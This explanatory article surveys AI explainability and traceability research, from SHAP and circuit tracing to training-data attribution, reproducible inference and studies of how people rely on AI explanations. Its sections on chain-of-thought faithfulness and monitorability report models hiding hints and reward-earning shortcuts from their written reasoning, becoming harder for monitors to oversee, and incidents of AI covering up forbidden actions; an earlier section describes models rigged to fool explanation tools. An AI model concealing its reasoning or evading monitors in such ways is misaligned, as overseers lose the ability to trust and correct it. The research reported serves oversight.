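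The experiments used small neural networks and did not cover the collections of decision trees that lenders more often use. The result is still bad news for a bank that plans to satisfy a regulator with a SHAP chart. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a crude but reliable remedy, which is to decide exactly what the user wants to know and query the model until the answer is clear. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether a model reacts to small changes in ten inputs, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. This assumes a limit on how sharply the output can change. A credit model can answer 20,000 queries quickly, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together.

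Other tests have found that the methods contradict each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues applied six methods to the same predictions. The methods often picked different inputs as the most important, and sometimes disagreed about whether an input pushed the output up or down. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because a method based on small changes measures something different from one based on a distant comparison case. But a bank that is free to choose its method can pick the one that gives the least embarrassing explanation.

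The bank can also deliberately rig its explanations. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, query the model with artificially altered cases, many of which look unlike any real person (a 20-year-old with a 30-year job history, say). Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a model can detect these cases and treat them differently. On a German credit dataset, their model classified real applicants by gender alone, yet the explanations could point to a harmless input instead. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. An explanation that the bank generates is therefore weak evidence in its favour unless someone independent has compared how the model treats real applicants who differ only in gender.

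More recent criticism concerns whether the methods can distinguish trained models from untrained ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that apparently responded to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing thousands of regions at once. The paper collects similar cases from AI, in which attribution and several methods for looking inside networks produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, even though these networks had learned nothing that an explanation could describe correctly.

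They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against rival accounts of the same computation. A regulator could sensibly ask for this. A simple first step is to run the bank's explanation software on a randomised copy of its model. If the reasons it produces look as convincing as those for the real model, the software's reasons should not go into a letter to an applicant.

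### Tracing the computation inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what happens between a model's inputs and outputs, which attribution leaves unexamined. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site where the company publishes this research, introduces the subject with the remark that "nobody really knows how [large language models] work internally".

In March 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing. The obvious approach would be to read the network's individual neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Circuit tracing gets round this with a more readable substitute:

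1. Researchers train a second network to reproduce what the neurons in each layer compute. It uses a far larger set of units, called features, but a penalty in training keeps nearly all of them switched off at any moment. A feature that is rarely active tends to respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.
2. They put the features in place of the neurons. The resulting "replacement model" is only an approximation. The largest version in the paper predicted the same next word as the original for about half of the test prompts.
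3. For the one prompt they want to explain, they add correction terms so that the substitute matches the original exactly. They also copy over the original's attention pattern, which determines the earlier words that the model draws on at each point.
4. With these parts held fixed, the influence of one active feature on another is a single number. The researchers draw features as points and influences as arrows, which gives an "attribution graph" running from the prompt to the answer.
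5. They delete the points that contribute little, look at texts that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group similar ones together.
6. They suppress or swap the features in the original model and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment on the model itself could have failed, which makes the explanation much stronger than a SHAP value.

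The Anthropic team estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These were prompts that interested the researchers, and many were short and simple, so a quarter is not the success rate to expect for a long conversation. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyse. Even the successful graphs include correction terms, which stand for computation that nobody has explained, and they don't show why the model attended to one word and not another, because the method copies the attention pattern.

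Access is another obstacle. Only the provider of the mortgage chatbot's model could trace a circuit for the bad recommendation, and it might have to do so for a version it no longer runs.

The ambition behind this work has since shrunk. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular safety problems and measuring whether its methods helped. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The team used to aim at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

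Explaining a whole model has proved difficult, but Lindsey's reasons for a narrower goal are mainly about what needs explaining. Anthropic needs to investigate incidents, including cyber exploits by AI systems against real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey observes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led to the action. A traceability law would require very similar information, which calls for an explanation of one event rather than of the whole model.

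Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to turn a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it works, into ordinary text. One stated reason for doing this is that older tools, such as attribution graphs, produce output that is itself complex. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the input from the compressed form, which here is text. Successful rebuilding would show that the text carries information about the activations, but not quite that the system doing the rebuilding interprets the text as a human reader would.

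According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Such a tool can help an investigator who has other evidence to compare with its output. That output alone would be a poor basis for telling a customer why the chatbot recommended a particular mortgage.

### Models built to be readable

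Rudin's advice to choose an interpretable model from the start is easiest to follow with tables of data, but researchers have tried to extend it to images and text. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published a paper on "concept bottleneck" models in 2020. One model grades arthritis from knee X-rays. It first estimates features a doctor would look for, such as bone spurs, and then computes the grade from those estimates alone. If a doctor sees that the model has missed a spur, she can correct that estimate and the model recomputes the grade. The models were about as accurate as ordinary ones on the tasks the team tested.

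However, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021 that the estimate for a concept in a bottleneck like this can also carry unrelated information, which the rest of the model then uses. A score labelled "bone spur: 0.7" may therefore contain information about something other than bone spurs, and a doctor reading it could not tell.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the parameters had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In one case they could trace how a model selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string in Python code. On a set of simple tasks, the parts of the model responsible were about sixteen times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar quality. Such models need a hundred to a thousand times as much computation as ordinary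 ones of equal ability, so nobody is likely to build a commercial assistant this way soon.

Ordinary models may be more readable than researchers used to think. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises recent work by the company Goodfire on individual neurons. When Goodfire switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons also had a single describable function. If these results hold up, step 1 of circuit tracing might become partly unnecessary. But testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the results apply to those companies' models, because the architectures are secret.

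### Reasoning that the model writes down

Most current language models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer a difficult question. This reasoning is in plain language and takes no extra work to produce. The mortgage bank could store it with every conversation as part of the operating record, provided its supplier reveals the full text. But it explains the model's computation only if the model really reached its answer by the reasoning it wrote, a property researchers call faithfulness.

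Early evidence suggested that a model's explanation of its answer might not describe how it reached that answer. Anthropic's researchers traced how a model added 36 and 59, and found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when asked how it got there, it described carrying the one, the standard school method, instead of the two paths the researchers had found.

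Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured faithfulness on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint had almost certainly caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought ought to mention it.

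Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. For improper hints, such as a message implying that someone had obtained the answer without authorisation, the rates were 20% and 29%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models had not simply left it out for brevity.

Chen and colleagues also trained models in six artificial settings where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Rewarding models for correct answers on hard problems made their explanations more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

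The models tested are now old, and a hint is unusually easy to leave out of an explanation because a model can use it without writing any working. When a calculation is too long for the model to do in one go, it has to write down the steps, so the text is likely to be informative. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. On some tasks the answer usually changed, but on others the model hardly used what it had written. A bank could run the same test on its chatbot.

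The evidence at the end of 2025 was quite encouraging for catching bad behaviour, as opposed to explaining an answer exactly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that in almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, though it took more compute to run.

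Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that this advantage might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an example from Google, a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had improved. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

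Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The damage is not inevitable, since OpenAI also accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models and found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The development record should still include whether a provider has ever penalised the written reasoning, because without that information an investigator cannot know how far to trust a chain of thought that looks clean.

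The longer-term difficulty is that better models need to write down less of their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied this indirectly, by measuring how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. They compared the effects of pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models had generated.

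Models that predicted text better after pretraining were also better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' control over their chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. This conclusion is in slight tension with OpenAI's finding a year earlier that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. However, the two studies measured different things, and a model may be able to control its reasoning without doing so.

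Evidence from outside OpenAI also suggests that as models improve, their written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring them. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects data showing that improvements in text prediction consistently accompany a greater ability to work without written reasoning, and asks all the leading companies to publish this relationship for their own models. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee through their visible reasoning.

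Developers may be able to slow or partly reverse this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways that monitoring a chain of thought can fail: the reasoning may omit the information needed to predict what the model will do, it may contain that information in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may misread a clear statement. The first failure is the most serious, because even a better monitor cannot recover missing information. Training models directly to write more informative reasoning improved monitorability in a range of settings, including in models where it had already deteriorated, and also made the reasoning more faithful. It is not yet clear how much of the improvement survives further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor, so a provider would have to repeat the tests for each new version.

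## Experiments on tracing outputs to training data and reproducing them

The explanation methods tested so far start from a finished model, so they don't show what in the training data led to its behavior. To find out why the bank's model counts a low income and a short job history so heavily against an applicant, an investigator has to look at the past loans. Training data attribution means trying to estimate which training examples shaped a given output. A more basic check is to rerun the model on the recorded input and see whether it gives the same output. Researchers have made much more progress on reproducing outputs than on tracing them to training data.

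### Removing records and retraining

The ideal way to test whether a training example mattered is to remove it, train the model again and see whether the output changes. Suppose a lender has a very simple model, which estimates an applicant's risk as the share of defaults among the ten most similar past borrowers. Six of them defaulted, so the risk is 0.60 and the lender refuses the loan. It then removes defaulters from the data without replacing them (the last column is explained below):

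| Defaulters removed | Defaults among those left | Risk after retraining | Outcome | Risk predicted by influence function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | Loan refused | 0.60 |
| 1 | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | Loan refused | 0.56 |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | Loan refused | 0.52 |
| 3 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 | Loan refused | 0.48 |
| 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | Loan granted | 0.44 |

The refusal doesn't depend on any single record. Removing any four of the six defaulters would reverse it, and there are fifteen such sets, so calling one of them the cause would be arbitrary. Correcting a mistake in the data might not help the applicant either. If one of the six had actually repaid, fixing that record would lower the estimate to 0.50, and the lender would still refuse.

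A bank with a small credit model can actually run this test, because retraining the model takes little time and computing power. A large language model can take months to train, so retraining one for every disputed answer is impractical.

### The influence function and its limits

Influence functions are a shortcut from statistics that estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, give the formula as

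I(x_tr, x_te) = g_teᵀ H⁻¹ g_tr

- x_tr is the training example, and x_te is the case whose output we want to trace.
- g_tr is the gradient for the training example. It is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the model's error on that example changes as the parameter increases.
- g_te is the same list for the traced case. The ᵀ turns the column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.
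- H is the Hessian, a square table showing how each slope of the total training error changes as each parameter moves. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the parameters into the distance they would actually travel.

A positive result predicts that the model would do worse on the traced case without the training example.

The lender's model has one parameter, the estimate itself, which minimises half the sum of squared errors over ten records. A defaulter is recorded as 1, so the gradient for that record is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. The Hessian is 10 because each record contributes 1, and g_te is 1 because we are tracing the estimate, not an error. The formula predicts that removing a defaulter changes the estimate by −0.40/10 = −0.04, which is nearly right for one record. But it also adds up the effects of separate removals, so after four it predicts an estimate of 0.44, which would mean a refusal.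 Retraining without those four records gives 0.33, and the applicant gets the loan.

The formula is harder to apply to large networks. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers have to approximate it, and a small error in the approximation can cause a large error in the answer. The formula also assumes that the training error has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. This holds for logistic regression, but a neural network's error has many low points, and developers usually stop training before the model reaches one.

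Randomness in training also makes outputs harder to trace to the data. Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so the same data can produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that no method can attribute these differences to the data, because the data did not cause them.

### How well the newer methods work

Most later methods keep the formula but compute it more efficiently. TRAK compresses each gradient by random projection, which mixes a long list of numbers into a much shorter one. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer. Researchers often test such methods by removing random sets of examples, retraining, and comparing the predicted changes with the real ones. A score of 1 means the method ranked the changes in exactly the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

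Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, scored close to 1. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that only the data can differ between two training runs. They work backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would have changed the output. In one test they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, an existing language model with two billion parameters, by training it further on a smaller dataset. When they removed a random 1% of that dataset, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. The predictions got worse when they removed 20%, for much the same reason as in the lender's table.

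Tracing each output with this method takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) is an attempt to handle many outputs at once.) It also works only if small changes in the data have smooth effects on training, which may require changing the training procedure.

The method works poorly over a full training run, which is longer than fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million parameters trained for 30,518 steps, the numbers grew so large that 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping them fixed the overflow, but the scores' agreement with retraining was still only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. For a model with 152 million parameters, agreement over stretches of just 100 steps was between 0.86 and 0.99.

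Lee and colleagues also found that rankings of the same individual blocks of text were almost unrelated from one training run to another, but patterns across whole kinds of data did carry over. When they removed all the worked arithmetic examples from part of the training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which partly explains the size of the effect. A provider may therefore be able to establish what kind of data its model learned something from, even if it can't identify the document.

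Li and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of how removing a single training example affects a model. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on a set of 1,024 short texts. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained it once on the full set and once without each of 50 chosen texts, making 2,550 runs in total. The effects predicted by their own method, LoRIF, had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method, LoGRA. Both correlations are much better than chance but too weak to establish that a particular document caused an output.

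They then applied LoRIF to Apertus-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, and describe this as attribution at frontier scale. The attribution covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples but none of the much larger pretraining data. Retraining the model was not feasible, so they tested the rankings by training it for one more step on the top-ranked examples. This made the traced answer more likely, but by well under 1%. An AI judge rated the top-ranked example completely irrelevant for 16% of questions, compared with 41% for LoGRA.

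*STRIDE* (2026) tests several methods of tracing outputs to pretraining data against the results of retraining on 256 subsets, using models of up to 1.38 billion parameters. Its own new method did best and took under ten hours on the largest model. One existing method scored about 0.07, close to chance. These models are small by current standards, and no comparable test has yet been done on a leading commercial model.

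### Facts that appear many times

The lender's example suggests that tracing should become harder when many records support the same conclusion. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function returns, so that it could have learned the answers only from the documents they supplied. They then measured what share of the right documents each attribution method placed at the top of its ranking.

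TRAK found about 90% of the documents when each fact appeared in only one, but less than 10% when each fact appeared in fifty. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. The fifty-document condition is more realistic, because real training data repeat most facts many times. Plain text matching did well throughout, though Yu and colleagues attribute this to the distinctive names in their documents.

Yu and colleagues also found much of the cause. Standard methods average over a whole document, although only a few words in it state the fact. The usual error measure also gives almost no weight to words the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives a word probability p, the gradient is multiplied by 1 − p, so at p = 0.99 only a hundredth of it is left. They removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points,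 depending on the method.

The correction for confident words also helped on an older set of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model lowered its accuracy on those facts by 8% without the correction and by 40% with it. So part of the poor record of these methods comes from fixable design choices. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased text and tracing facts, and found that no method was best on all three.

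### Searching the training data for matching text

Another approach is to search the training data for the same words as the output, without measuring influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all their training data. The data for the largest of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

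The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. For each point in the model's answer, the tool finds the longest passage starting there that appears word for word in the data. It keeps the longest and most unusual passages, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely they match the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

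A user can click on "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair" and read a web page containing those words, which helps with checking facts and finding copied text. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output, or even as evidence that the output is true. If a phrase occurs in thousands of documents, removing the one shown would probably not change the output.

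An influential document may also share no wording with the output. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that the passages with the most influence on a factual answer are not always those that state the fact, though the two coincide more often in larger models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) found, in a retraining test on four sentences, that removing the examples chosen by a gradient method degraded the model more than removing those chosen by text matching.

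Li and colleagues found that two gradient methods identified the same conversation in OLMo-3-7B's fine-tuning data as the top influence on the model's answers to many sensitive questions. In that conversation, an assistant responded to a hateful request with a disclaimer and then complied. A search for examples similar to the questions missed it because the questions were about other things, such as the effects of verbal abuse. Li and colleagues think the model may have learned to give a disclaimer and then comply, and they suggest replacing such answers and testing the model again.

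Exact matching is also easy to defeat. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a longer piece of code often prevents OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which applies OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgments, may have the most awkward result for accountability. About 86% of the copied words were in the model's intermediate reasoning, and only about 1% were in the decision itself. Similarly, the mortgage chatbot could reproduce phrases from a guide for home buyers even if no training document contained its unsuitable recommendation. The bank couldn't run the search anyway, because the search requires the full training data, which the providers of most commercial models don't release.

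### Models that claim to trace their outputs by design

Because tracing a finished model is so hard, developers could try to build models that are easier to trace. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model that "can trace any token it generates" to the prompt, to human concepts and to its training data. A later post from the company, *Alignment Without Retraining*, refers to finding the documents that "shaped" an output, and describes the method as retrieving the training passages closest in meaning, out of 11 billion. Closeness in meaning is a looser version of what OLMoTrace measures, and it does not show that the output would have been different without those passages. Guide Labs says a full evaluation will follow, but for now the claim to trace causes lacks the necessary evidence.

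*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard and Guide Labs, describes a related design in much more detail. Just before the model chooses its next word, it expresses its internal state as a mixture of a few "prototypes", plus whatever they don't capture. Training pulls each prototype towards a cluster of similar passages, so a user can see which clusters contributed to a word. For models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, average accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of that of ordinary models. Tracing an output was about 500 times faster than with EK-FAC.

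The speed is a real advance, but it is less clear that the traces are right. Ley and colleagues found substantial overlap between their rankings and EK-FAC's, but noted that EK-FAC is not the ground truth. In Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, EK-FAC scored only 0.39 against retraining. The prototypes also cover only the last stage of the network, and the earlier stages are as hard to interpret as in any other model.

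### Why the same prompt can give different answers

The bank can fairly easily achieve the reproducibility that Kroll demands for its credit model. If it keeps the parameters and the application, it can run the model again and get 0.60. Reproducing a language model's output is harder. The model computes a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random. Setting the "temperature" to 0 makes it always take the most probable token, but even then the same prompt can produce different answers.

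In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified the main reason a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect a sum. If we add 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtract 10²⁰, the computer gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. If we do the subtraction first, it gives 0.1. This effect was well known, and many engineers blamed the differing outputs on processors finishing their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order.

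Thinking Machines Lab showed that this rarely happens when a language model generates text. Instead, the order depends on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens comes first, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

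The lab asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". That difference is harmless, but an investigator who repeated the mortgage conversation and got different advice could not tell whether someone had altered the log or the server had been busier that day.

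### Making answers repeatable, and the cost

The lab rewrote the basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, have since cut the extra time to about 34%.

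Some cases are much worse than these averages. *CoRun* (2026) reports that one repeatable matrix multiplication took up to 36 times as long as the standard version. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that if one user in a batch needs a repeatable answer, everyone's requests in that batch must go through the slower operations. In one test, this cut the server's output by 56%.

Newer systems try to keep the fast standard operations. LLM-42 generates text quickly, checks it against a repeatable calculation, and corrects any token that differs. *BlockLock* (2026) always uses a batch of 256 places and fills the empty ones with dummy work, which wastes computation when few people are using the service. *Vosti* (2026) offers a formal proof that its software gives repeatable answers under stated assumptions. It also notes that SGLang, its rival vLLM and the Chinese company DeepSeek have all added repeatable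 modes to production software. But in January 2026, LLM-42 described the use of such modes as largely limited to debugging and verification.

The remaining obstacle is therefore mostly cost. Paying a third more for computation seems reasonable for a chatbot that gives mortgage advice, but perhaps not for one that writes birthday poems.

### What a replay proves

To replay an answer, an investigator needs the customer's question, the model's exact parameters, the hidden instructions, the sampling settings and any documents the chatbot looked up. She also needs the same software and type of processor, because the lab's fix does not guarantee identical results if either changes. The bank can record most of this, but only the provider can keep the old model available. If the provider updates the model without notice and does not keep the old version, the investigator cannot replay the answer.

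A successful replay shows that this model produces this output when given this input. If a long answer matches word for word, that is strong evidence that the output came from the model named in the log and that nobody edited it afterwards. A match on a single number is weaker evidence, since the bank's three-line rule would also return 0.60.

A replay does not show why the model produced the output. Running the loan application again only gives 0.60 again. But repeatability makes counterfactual tests of a chatbot reliable. If an investigator changes the income in the mortgage customer's question and gets a different recommendation, she knows that the new income caused the change, not the number of other people using the server.

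## Experiments with people

Even a correct explanation is useful only if someone can act on it. The loan officer has to notice when the model is wrong, and the refused applicant has to find out whether she has grounds for complaint. The published principles also assume that developers who read them will follow them. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions by giving groups of people, usually assigned at random, different information and comparing what they did.

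### Readable models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. The model used either two facts about each flat or eight. Some participants could see how much each fact added to the price, while others saw only the prediction. For nearly every flat, all versions gave the same prediction, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

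People who could see inside the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model with its workings hidden, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate. The researchers also invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see that figure corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

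Too much information seems to be the cause. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual flats nearly eliminated the difference. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a readable model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. This evidence is weaker because it compares separate experiments. The result about mistakes also depends heavily on one invented flat, and participants in the first three experiments earned the same however well they did.

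This doesn't refute Rudin's case for readable models, since an auditor with a week to study a model is in a very different position from someone paid $2.50 to estimate flat prices. But showing a loan officer the whole model won't necessarily help her catch more mistakes.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations improve decisions that a person and an AI make together. Earlier studies, including one on loan defaults, had found that they did, but in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than the person and AI together, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more often. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good: judging whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Some of the 1,626 participants worked alone,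 some saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, and some saw an explanation as well. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words, and for the logic questions it was a short argument.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, which is not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by a human expert did no better.

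The participants were online workers who learned after each answer whether they were right. A loan officer waits years to see whether a borrower defaults, and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. She therefore has much less chance to learn when to distrust the model.

### Language models that explain themselves

Both studies predate chatbots that justify their answers in fluent prose. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from an imaginary assistant called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer appeared either by itself or with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

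In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used problems that their participants would struggle to check. They asked 125 high school graduates to judge answers to science and mathematics problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Again, half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct judgment. Each group of 25 saw the answers alone or with one of four additions: the full reasoning written by the model DeepSeek R1, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

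| Experiment | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| | With explanation | 78% | 83% |
| | With sources | 73% | 68% |
| | With both | 80% | 77% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| | With full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| | With summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| | With argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
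| | With arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people accept more right and wrong answers. Sources were more useful, because they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But people shown only sources still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, and they clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which probably explains why participants accepted so many wrong answers.

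People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did this. In one, the model wrote that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million. A better model would presumably contradict itself less often, which would make its wrong answers harder to spot.

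Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures only partly support this. Reading the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which would be a benefit. The groups were small, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Showing people arguments for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most.

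They also asked whether each explanation had helped participants understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning that R1 wrote before answering. R1's reasoning may not have been faithful to its computation either, but whether people feel they understand a system is clearly a poor test of whether an explanation describes it.

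In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one chain of thought leading to a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. The researchers had planted errors in most of the chains. Readers noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details but only 39% of omissions, where the reasoning skipped an important premise or step. About 16% reported an error in sound reasoning. Words such as "definitely" and "obvious" made readers less likely to notice a problem, and people who agreed with the verdict tended to report fewer errors.

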